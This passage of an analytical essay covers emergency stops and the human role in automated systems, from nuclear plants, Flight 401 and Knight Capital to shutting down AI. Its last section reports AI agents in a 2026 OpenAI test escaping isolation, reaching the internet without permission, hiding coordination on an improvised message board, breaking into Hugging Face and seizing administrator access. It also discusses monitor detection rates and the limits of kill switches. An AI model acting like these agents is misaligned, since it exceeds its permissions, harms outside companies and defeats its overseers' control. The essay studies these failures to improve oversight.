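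Leveson refutes the claim that every safety measure makes a system more complex, but she does not show that engineers can make a nuclear plant simple enough. Dulac and colleagues write that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but give no figures for how often this works or what it costs. Perrow doubted that companies would accept the cost. He mentioned that Canadian reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient.

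Both sides want simpler systems with looser coupling, so they are closer than their language suggests. They disagree about what to do with dangerous systems that nobody has managed to simplify. Perrow would shut some of them down. Dulac and colleagues regard the acceptable level of risk as a moral and political question that engineers can inform but cannot answer.

Checklists have a similar limit. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) goes through all five levels and sets out what could threaten each safety function and how. This should find many missing safeguards, but it is less likely to find a combination of failures that nobody has thought of, which was Perrow's original worry.

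### The stops that nobody investigates

Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from accidents, and accidents are a biased sample. If an operator stops a process in time, there is usually nothing to investigate. Suppose operators use an emergency stop 1,000 times and it works 950 times. Investigators study all 50 failures but only 1 in 100 of the successes. They end up with about 60 cases, and the stop failed in 84% of them, although its real failure rate was 5%.

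Perrow saw this problem in accident reports. He wrote that investigators who find conditions A and B at a wrecked plant tend to blame them, but nobody visits the plants that had both conditions and no accident. The bias also affects how operators are judged. Breaking a rule is recorded as operator error if the plant is wrecked, but may go unnoticed if it saves the plant.

Luck can make it hard to tell whether safeguards failed or worked. After a gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. They were less deadly because, for example, the wind was blowing the other way or few people lived nearby. Every safeguard meant to contain the gas had failed, but a list of disasters would leave these releases out. Accident reports can therefore make emergency stops look less effective than they are,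 while a low death toll can make the other layers look more effective.

Both sides of the dispute chose cases that favoured their conclusions. Perrow began with a plant that had melted down, and the high-reliability researchers began with organisations known for not having accidents. A fairer test would compare many similar plants, including those that had no accidents. Perrow says his theory is supported by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker's 1999 study of the petroleum industry, which made this kind of comparison, measuring complexity and coupling.

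For automatic trips, the NRC's reliability studies avoid much of the bias because they include faults that staff found during routine tests. A plant can test a breaker every month by opening it, but it cannot so easily test whether an operator would shut down a profitable process on a suspicion. If the operator does so and the suspicion was right, there will be no accident to prove it, and managers may remember only the lost production.

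## Designing the work of the person in the loop

An operator whose job is to stop a dangerous process may go for months without needing to. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how, over the previous 15 years, automation had created more and more jobs with a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. How well a person can do such a job depends partly on how engineers divide the work between person and machine.

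### What happens if nobody answers

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a ten-level scale of automation for remote-controlled underwater vehicles. The scale runs from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides what to do and whether to tell anyone.

The levels in between matter most for emergency stops. At level 5 the computer chooses an action but waits for a person to approve it. At level 6 it announces the action early enough for the person to stop it, and goes ahead if they don't. At level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. When an automatic system fails and a person has to take over, the work drops from one of the higher levels to level 1, often without warning.

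| The person's job | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The action does not happen | NORAD's commander releasing each outgoing warning after 1980 |
| Supervise and interrupt | The machine carries on | Operators watching a reactor's emergency cooling |
| Take over after a failure | Nobody is in control | A driver whose self-steering car hands back the wheel |

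Designers should choose the arrangement in which an operator's lapse does less harm. Suppose an operator misses one prompt in ten. If a protective shutdown needs his approval, the plant goes unprotected in a tenth of emergencies. If the shutdown goes ahead unless he stops it, his lapses cause only some unnecessary shutdowns. A missile launch should require approval, because a missed prompt would do more harm if the missile launched by default. By this test, Con Edison was right, after the 1977 blackout, to plan automatic load shedding for overloaded ties.

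### An approval that checked nothing

Even when a person approves every action, each approval is only as good as the information behind it. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the NRC (Kelly and Boring, 2009), includes a case from 27 November 1991. A patient was about to have radiation treatment from a machine that moves a small radioactive source through a tube. The physicist picked up another patient's chart and typed in the settings from it. The machine printed out the settings, and he and a doctor compared the printout with the same chart before starting the treatment.

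The settings matched the chart because they had come from it. Someone nearby then asked how long the treatment would last. The doctor said about a minute and a half, and the physicist said more than 400 seconds. They rechecked the chart and found the mistake, but the patient's lips had already received an unintended dose of radiation.

The casual question revealed what the formal check had missed, presumably because the doctor knew roughly what this patient's treatment should be. Two people had approved the settings, but both had relied on a single source of information, like the four command posts that displayed NORAD's simulated attack.

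### What automation leaves for people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Designers often think of operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but they can only automate tasks they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, including emergencies that nobody foresaw.

Operators who only watch an automatic controller get out of practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but after years of watching, he may overshoot in one direction and then the other, as a beginner does. His knowledge of the plant fades too, yet he has to take over when something is wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never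 acquire those skills.

Even a skilled operator needs time to find out what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in immediately to rescue an automated plant must act on very little information.

People are also bad at watching for rare events. Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice if the alarms stop working. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

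An operator can also wrongly decide that an alarm is faulty. In another of Kelly and Boring's cases, from 1992, a radioactive source stayed inside an 82-year-old patient for almost four days after treatment. The doctor and three technologists knew that a radiation alarm was flashing, but they assumed it was malfunctioning. They reset it and sent her back to her nursing home without using the portable radiation meter they had. She died the day after the source came out, and the NRC's medical consultant thought the radiation had probably contributed to her death.

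Bainbridge's last difficulty is checking a computer's decisions. If a company installed the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, nobody can check each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether the results look reasonable.

Much of Bainbridge's argument about the ironies of automation is reasoning rather than measurement. To show how much people value their skills, she tells an anecdote about an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Running it manually may also have kept those operators in practice. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited her argument in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persisted.

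### Four minutes over the Everglades

Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 is a good test of Bainbridge's argument because almost nothing on the aircraft was broken. It was approaching Miami on the night of 29 December 1972 with 176 people on board when the light that confirms the nose landing gear is locked into place did not come on. The crew broke off the landing and climbed to 2,000 feet (610 metres). The captain then told the first officer to switch on the autopilot, and the crew turned their attention to the light.

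The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what followed in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973). The autopilot could hold the aircraft at a chosen altitude, but a pilot could cancel this function by pressing on the control column with 15 or 20 pounds of force, depending on which of two computers was in use. The autopilot itself stayed on, and its lever did not move. A light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from the pilots' panels, but no alarm sounded.

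The captain may have pressed on the control column when he turned to send the second officer below to look at the landing gear. After that, the autopilot held the nose at a steady angle but no longer kept the aircraft at 2,000 feet. One or both pilots then reduced engine power, probably to correct the speed, and the aircraft began to descend.

| Time before the crash | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes 48 seconds | The aircraft dips by about 100 feet, probably as it loses altitude hold |
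| 2 minutes 40 seconds | The first reduction in power starts the long descent |
| 1 minute 34 seconds | A half-second chime signals that the aircraft is 250 feet off its altitude, and nobody comments |
| 32 seconds | An air traffic controller who has seen a reading of 900 feet asks how things are coming along |
| 7 seconds | The first officer says, "We did something to the altitude" |
| 2 seconds | A low-altitude warning begins to sound |

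The NTSB counted 99 deaths, and two more people died of their injuries more than a week after the crash. Investigators found that both bulbs in the landing-gear light had burned out. They found no other fault that contributed to the accident. The FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a later summary by the US aviation regulator, gives 112 deaths and attributes the crash to an unnoticed disconnection of the autopilot. That explanation is misleading because the autopilot was still on, and a complete disconnection might have been easier to notice.

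Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously, and this autopilot did not. Her point about practice also applies, because Eastern did not allow its pilots to fly in the mode into which the autopilot had slipped. The NTSB found that the crew did not know how little force would change the aircraft's path in that mode. Pilots testified that they depended on the autopilot more than its designers had expected.

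The crew were too busy to look at the instruments. The whole sequence took less than five minutes, so they had not grown bored from half an hour of watching. Nor had they forgotten how to fly, since the first officer had been flying by hand until the captain ordered the autopilot on. If either pilot had checked the altimeter after the chime, he would probably have had time to recover.

One pilot should have done nothing except fly and watch the instruments. Eastern's training already required this, but the captain had not assigned the job to anyone. The omission was dangerous because the autopilot made it seem as if somebody was flying.

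The controller could also have helped. He had noticed the low reading, but he knew that his display sometimes showed a wrong altitude for up to three radar sweeps, and he was handling five other flights. When he asked his vague question, the crew replied that they wanted to turn back, which reassured him. If he had told them the altitude he saw, they would have had about half a minute to act. The NTSB recommended procedures for controllers who notice altitude deviations, and urged the FAA to speed up its rules on devices that warn crews when they are too close to the ground.

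### Experiments on taking over

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris published an experiment on how people take over when automation fails. Participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a computer program that makes decisions or recommendations in a narrow field. When the program failed, poor awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions. Participants' awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working.

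Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had stopped working things out and begun to receive answers passively. If they were right, a better display might not be enough, because a person can have all the information in front of him without thinking about it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) took the idea further with an experiment that compared ways of sharing a control task, including intermediate levels of automation meant to keep the operator involved.

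However, giving people more to do does not always help. Bainbridge describes several earlier experiments with mixed results. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single variable better by hand, but that pilots in a cockpit simulator, who had much more to do, did better with an autopilot. In another experiment, people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Johannsen and Rouse found that an autopilot left pilots more time to plan during an emergency on the aircraft, although they planned less when the difficulty came from outside conditions.

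These results suggest that automation should take over more work when people are busy and hand some back when they are less busy. People seem inclined to do the opposite. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's observation that operators let the computer do most of the work when there was little to do, and overrode it much more often when there was a lot.

### How much a few more minutes help

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), written for the NRC, sets out a way to estimate how often operators make mistakes. It includes a time-reliability curve, which shows the chance that a crew has still not diagnosed a problem at a given time after the first alarm. The chance is close to 100% in the first minute and falls steeply after that.

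SPAR-H, a later method that Kelly and Boring teach, replaces the curve with a few steps. An analyst starts with a 1% chance that a crew fails to diagnose the problem, then multiplies it by factors for time, stress, training, displays and so on.

| Conditions | Multiplier | Chance of failing to diagnose |
|---|---|---|
| The usual time for such a problem | 1 | 1% |
| Barely enough time | 10 | 10% |
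| More than half an hour, and up to twice the usual time | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| More than half an hour, and over twice the usual time | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| The usual time, but misleading displays | 50 | 50% |
| Misleading displays, and over twice the usual time | 50 × 0.01 | 0.5% |

In these estimates, a crew with ample time is a thousand times less likely to fail than one with barely enough.

The last row looks far too optimistic. The crew at Three Mile Island had hours to act, but their instruments were misleading and they took more than two hours to close the block valve. Multiplying the factors assumes that extra time helps a misled crew as much as any other. But the operators had stopped looking for a leak because they believed they understood the problem. Giving the same people more time may add little if they keep the same idea, just as a third identical channel adds little to a trip system.

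Bainbridge divides the work between equipment and operators according to how fast a process can go wrong. If stopping is simple and cheap, equipment should do it automatically. If trouble develops within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, she says, nobody should build the process. If the process can safely be left alone for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.

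When operators have time to act but not to think, they can gain time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking. If the response needs more actions than they can perform in time, equipment should do some of them. An automatic stop is not always available. In an aircraft, for example, something has to keep the plane flying while the crew thinks.

Leaving the first minutes to automatic equipment makes sense only if operators don't override it during that time. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling within three minutes of it starting. If Bainbridge is right about how long it takes to get a feel for a process, they could hardly have had a reliable understanding of the plant's condition by then.

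### New control rooms after 1979

After the accident, the NRC required US nuclear plants to make changes that addressed most of the crew's difficulties. Plants had to show operators the actual position of relief valves, instead of relying on a lamp that showed only the command sent to the valve. They also installed a summary display of the few readings that show whether the core is safe, so that operators did not have to search for them among a hundred alarms.

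They also put an engineering adviser on each shift, who had no controls to operate and could concentrate on what the readings meant. There is a strong case for this, since a newcomer spotted the missing tie in New York and perhaps also the open valve at Three Mile Island. But the New York supervisor was at home and could not see the displays. An adviser needs to be close enough to follow events while staying detached enough to question the crew's explanation.

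New emergency procedures were based on symptoms. Each older procedure covered a particular fault, such as a broken pipe, and was useful only if operators had identified the fault correctly. With a symptom-based procedure, operators start from readings such as the temperature and pressure of the water and follow steps to keep the core cool, whatever the cause. Such a procedure would have given the crew at Three Mile Island a reason to leave the pumps running even if they didn't know about the valve.

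Plants also expanded simulator training, which can give operators practice with events they may never face at work. But a simulator can only reproduce what its designers understand, as the operators' training before 1979 had shown. Bainbridge recommends using simulators to teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems as well as specific responses.

Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in relying on procedures. No set of instructions covers every event, so the plant needs operators to notice when the instructions do not fit, yet their training teaches them to follow those instructions. Symptom-based procedures reduce this problem because many different faults produce the same few symptoms, but operators still have to recognise a false reading. There is a similar risk if operators come to depend on computer displays and then lose them in an emergency. She thought it sensible to wire the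 most important instruments directly and keep the computer for detail.

### Did the changes work?

In SPAR-H, symptom-based procedures, good displays and thorough training each halve the estimated chance that a crew fails to diagnose a problem. A crew with all three would fail about once in 800 times, compared with once in two for a crew with misleading displays. But these multipliers are round numbers for analysts to apply, and they do not measure what happened after the reforms.

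Kelly and Boring also report less encouraging findings from actual events. The NRC sends special teams to investigate significant events at nuclear plants. The teams identified problems with procedures in 65% of 40 reports, with training in 40%, and with the design of controls and displays in 40%. A 2002 review of 37 events found inadequate procedures 19 times, inadequate knowledge or training 14 times, and failures to respond to warnings from the industry or from within the company seven times.

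The same review lists only one case of ineffective indications of an abnormal condition. This is weak evidence that the new displays did better than the new procedures, because the investigators may have looked harder at procedures. Mistakes in command and teamwork were by far the most common kind of error during the events, with 14 cases, and a better display does not help much with those.

Some of the events were serious. At the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas in January 1996, analysts put the chance of core damage at about 1 in 190 and attributed all of the added risk to human error. They attributed 82% of the added risk to human error at McGuire in 1993 and 48% at Haddam Neck the same year.

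None of this shows that the reforms failed, because these reports leave out crews that avoided trouble thanks to a clear display or a good procedure. The share of accidents that involve human error can also rise while people make fewer mistakes. Suppose a country has 100 accidents, half caused by human error and half by equipment. If better equipment cuts equipment accidents to 25 and better training cuts human-error accidents to 40, the human share rises from 50% to 62%.

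The US has had no meltdowns since 1979, as we would expect if the reforms worked, but plants also changed their equipment and maintenance in those years, and meltdowns were already rare. The reforms probably helped, and their largest benefit was probably that operators no longer had to identify the fault before they could protect the core.

### Someone to blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has made a more basic objection. She argues that a company may keep a human supervisor who has little real control over an automated system and mainly takes the blame when it fails. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

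The official account of Flight 401 partly supports her. The NTSB described an autopilot that could stop holding altitude without an alarm, a chime that lasted half a second, and an airline rule that kept pilots from learning how the autopilot behaved. Yet its statement of the probable cause mentions only the crew's failure to monitor the instruments and their preoccupation with the light. Someone who read only that statement would conclude that the crew's carelessness alone caused the crash.

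One reply to Elish is that many supervisors do have real control. Officers rejected NORAD's false warnings, and an operator at Salem shut down the reactor after both automatic breakers jammed. Removing those people because other supervisors serve as scapegoats would have made both systems more dangerous. These cases show that the problem lies in how companies design the job, though they don't resolve Elish's point about supervisors who lack the time or information to intervene.

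Investigators can also look beyond the operator. Kelly and Boring teach the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's view that human error is a symptom of deeper trouble and the starting point of an investigation. This view makes it harder for others to escape blame by pointing to the operator, though it can leave nobody responsible. In an article by Sharon Beder that the course reprints, the risk engineer Mark Tweeddale says that looking for someone to blame is like peeling an onion, because every mistake leads back to another person's and in the end nothing is left.

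Philip Thornton, who led an Australian society for social responsibility in engineering, disagrees in the same article. He thinks engineers who could be prosecuted for unsafe work are less likely to give in when someone wants to save money on safety. His argument suggests that responsibility should go to whoever had the time, information and authority to prevent the accident, which is a better answer to Elish than blaming the operator or blaming nobody. On Flight 401, that included the captain, who could have told one pilot to watch the altimeter, and the people who designed an autopilot that could silently stop holding altitude.

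## Emergency shutdown of AI systems

On 1 August 2012, a faulty trading program at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, sent millions of unwanted orders to the market. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million. The program did not use AI, but companies that run AI systems have since had similar trouble. Their software acted quickly and in many places at once, while the people in charge were still working out what was happening.

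### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US stock market regulator, the SEC, explains how the router failed. In late July, a Knight technician installing new code on the router's eight servers missed one. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a new type of order switched it on. The old code was supposed to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had accidentally disabled that function in 2005 and never retested the code. The server therefore kept sending orders, and the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

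Knight had some warning. In the 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old program. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen did not show the limit, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

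Staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders reaching those servers then activated the old code there too, which made the problem worse.

Knight's staff could have stopped the trading without finding the fault, by disconnecting the router from the market. But the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance for technicians on when to disconnect it. The operator in New York in 1977 did have a five-minute limit, though he did not keep to it.

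Disconnecting the router would still have left a hazard in the positions it had already taken. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. It lost the $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10 million for each minute the router ran. Unlike a reactor's decay heat, which starts to fall as soon as the reactor stops, the positions remained until someone sold the shares or bought them back.

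### Cars that stopped in the road

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. The driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car sends a request for a remote employee to confirm that its choice is the safest. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars stood in the road while waiting for an answer.

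Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages, which each lasted at least two minutes according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes them as more than 1,500 stalled cars. But a company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

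A car stopped in a traffic lane is not in a safe state. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry's standard for automated driving should set a minimum for what counts as a safe state. He thinks a car should get a lower automation rating if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. During the 1977 blackout, New York's subway controllers sent trains to the nearest station instead of stopping them in the tunnels. Waymo eventually did something similar by suspending its service and telling its cars to pull over and park.

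The decisions also came too slowly. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. A small staff can serve a large fleet if cars need help at different times, but the power cut affected hundreds of cars at once. Even a modest overload can create a long queue. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistants could answer 70 requests a minute and the cars sent 80. After half an hour, 300 requests would be waiting, and the next car would wait more than four minutes for an answer.

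Smith speculates that poor sorting of requests could have made the delays worse. Some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so the assistants may have needed to free them in a particular order. Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo has since started giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests awaiting an answer, although each car then makes more decisions without human help. A car whose request goes unanswered still needs to be able to reach a safe place on its own.

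### How OpenAI noticed and stopped its agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. To measure how well its models could attack software, OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards and relied on isolating them from the internet, but the isolation failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains what OpenAI noticed and when, and the company's technical report gives further dates and times.

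| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July problems did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
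| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents crashed a shared service | Staff rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI had not detected the break-in |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised another alert | Staff began stopping the test five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff connected the agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running at all |

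During the five and a half hours on 19 July, agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters. A faster response that day could have protected the cluster but not Hugging Face, which the agents had broken into eight days earlier.

The best chance to prevent the break-in was on 27 June. The staff on call had traced the alert to the right test and knew that agents were using the message board. They decided that they did not have to stop the test, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were unable to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI mostly agrees. It wrote in its public summary that some early signs "should have" led to an earlier response, but in its technical report only that they "could have".

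After the test was stopped, staff still had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and rebuild the compromised cluster. On 19 July, agents running a different model had regained administrator access with the help of material that earlier agents had left behind. A company that stops one AI system may therefore leave behind stolen passwords or open accounts that another system or a person can use.

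It was also hard to confirm that everything had stopped. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the model family mainly responsible was shut down. Six days later, they found another version of the model still in use and shut that down too. At Three Mile Island, operators needed to know the valve's position, not just the command sent to it. OpenAI similarly needed a reliable list of every copy of the model and a way to check each one.

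### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has since changed how its staff respond to alerts. Its monitoring programs check the reasoning a model writes as it works, and the actions it takes, for signs of danger. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, staff need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they wanted a reason to stop it. This makes it easier for a tired or junior person to act, because the company expects a pause and nobody has to prove that something terrible is about to happen. Pausing a test also does fairly little harm, since it usually loses some computing time and delays research.

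However, an accurate alert can still seem harmless. On 27 June, staff correctly traced the activity to a particular test, and a similar team might call such an alert false because the test is known. A better rule would let the activity continue only if staff could show that the agents had permission for what they were doing.

Thirty minutes is also a long time for software. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being discovered, so if both steps took the full 30 minutes, the agents could keep working for an hour. That is much better than five and a half hours, but still longer than the 45 minutes in which Knight lost its money.

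OpenAI is therefore working on equipment that would end a test automatically if staff did not answer an alert within a short time. For severe cases, the company eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures", which would not require a person to respond. This follows Bainbridge's advice to automate a stop when trouble develops faster than an operator can respond.

An automatic stop can only respond to trouble that something detects. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI used the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is a weaker guide to how well the monitors would detect something new. OpenAI also had monitors before the incident but was not running them on this test.

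According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic, another AI company, ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time and never caught 20. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so these are not the detection rates to expect in ordinary use. Still, the results show the same limit as identical trip channels in a reactor. Running the monitoring again could help with the 12 attacks it sometimes caught, but the 20 it never caught would need a different kind of check.

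### Where the comparison with a power plant fails

In one respect, an AI model is much easier to stop than a reactor. It produces no decay heat after shutdown, and a company can usually save the model's work and resume later. Most of the danger comes from stopping it while it is controlling something, such as a car in traffic, or while people are depending on it.

In other respects it is harder. A reactor is in one building, while a company may run thousands of copies of a model on computers in several countries. Suppose it runs 1,000 copies, and a stop command works on each with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stop is:

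$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

On average, one copy would keep running. This would hardly matter for most purposes, just as a reactor can shut down with one control rod stuck, but it would matter much more if the remaining copy had access to other systems.

As Axios puts it, there is "no single plug to pull". A company can instead cut off something that all copies of an AI system need, such as their passwords or network connection. Salesforce sells a product that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials that an agent needs to continue. Cutting off access may still work when a stop command sent to each copy fails, because it works in a different way. But if every stop depends on the same password system, an agent that has gained control of that system could make them all fail together, which is called a common-cause failure.

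None of this helps with copies outside the company's control. Some developers publish their models for download, and others may have theirs stolen. In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid authorisation, which could in principle stop a model anywhere. Axios reports that existing versions of this technology would need better protection against tampering, and that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate. Whoever issued the authorisations would also have a great deal of power, and a fault in the system could stop many harmless programs at once.

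Researchers also do not yet know whether people could reliably stop a very capable AI system that resisted, a difficulty that no reactor presents.

### The stop button in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act uses wording unusually close to that of machine safety. It covers high-risk systems, which include some used to choose job applicants or to help run critical infrastructure. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output.

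The safe-state wording is useful because it rules out a button that cuts the power regardless of the consequences. But the safe state depends on the system. If an employer switches off a program that ranks job applicants, staff can read the applications themselves. A water company that switches off the program running its pumps needs somebody or something else to run them straight away, and it would have to work out who or what before it needed the button.

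These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amendment that came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The text from the Council of the European Union lists late technical standards among the reasons for the delay. Companies need such standards to turn a phrase like "safe state" into something an engineer can build and test.

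Article 14 would probably not have applied to the test at OpenAI, because it concerns high-risk systems that companies sell or put into use, and the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them down completely. Developers would also have to report incidents and keep records for investigators.

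Under a bipartisan bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The response would depend on the severity of the incident, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* adds that loss of control over a system is one of the emergencies that could lead to an order. A company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking the required shutdown capability and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order.

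The bill would let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decide which companies, models and incidents to cover. The announcement from Lieu's office refers to incidents in which a "deployed" model goes rogue. If the agency covered only models that customers can use, it would leave out the internal model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, one of the two incidents the sponsors cite as reasons for the bill.

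### Would a required off switch help?

*AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) argues that governments should not have to invent a procedure during an emergency. Its main example is an order that the US Commerce Department issued on 12 June 2026, after Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of an Anthropic model. The department used export controls, a trade measure meant for other purposes, to keep foreign nationals from using two of the company's models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

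This is good evidence for preparing options between doing nothing and a complete shutdown. It also shows that writing those options into law is not enough. The government had ordered a partial restriction, but the company's equipment could only carry out a full one. A law that allows graduated orders therefore needs to ensure that companies can slow a system down, or withdraw one dangerous ability, without switching off the rest.

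The June order also illustrates the objection that other services may depend on the system. A company that runs its customer service on an AI model can probably manage without it for a few days. A hospital or an electricity utility might not, and stopping the model could then do more harm than the fault. Slowing the system down is not always safer either. If Waymo's assistants had answered requests half as fast, more cars would have stood in the road for longer. Customers with critical work need a tested substitute, such as an older model or trained staff.

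False alarms are a stronger objection to shutting down an AI system than to requiring the ability to do so. That ability does not itself cause false alarms, although someone could misuse it or trigger it by accident. As at NORAD, the evidence people need before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. OpenAI can reasonably pause an internal test on weak evidence, but a government should want much better evidence before it shuts down a service with millions of users.

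A developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the objection about distributed copies is correct. A switch is still useful because it can stop the copies on the developer's own computers, which would have been enough to stop the agents in July 2026. But the objection does count against treating the switch as a reason to release a dangerous model or to spend less on preventing model theft.

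A more basic problem is that OpenAI could already stop its test. The delay was in deciding to, and the bill's shutdown requirement would not have made the on-call staff decide differently on 27 June. A government order would probably have come too late as well, because OpenAI itself did not connect its agents to the break-in until a week after it ended, and officials would have known even less. Government orders seem better suited to a company that refuses to stop, or to a danger that lasts for weeks. For anything faster, the decision has to come from the people or equipment watching the system. The bill's incident reports could help them, if the lessons reached other companies more reliably than the Davis-Besse warning reached Three Mile Island.

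A shutdown requirement still seems worth having. Some companies may be less able to stop their systems than OpenAI was, and they have little reason to find out before an emergency. Lieu cites polling in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement, though their support is not evidence that the switches would work.

A company's own assurance that its controls are adequate is not enough. When Knight Capital's order router failed in 2012, US brokers were already legally required to have controls against erroneous orders. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, and its chief executive had signed the annual certificate that March, less than five months before the failure. The SEC found that, in its reviews, the firm had never considered whether it needed protection against a malfunction in the router.

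A law on AI shutdown could require a company to run a drill instead of obtaining a certificate. The company would order its staff to shut down a system without advance notice, time them, and count the copies still running afterwards. It can use a test system so that no customers are cut off, whereas Con Edison could not practise cutting power to part of New York without causing a blackout.
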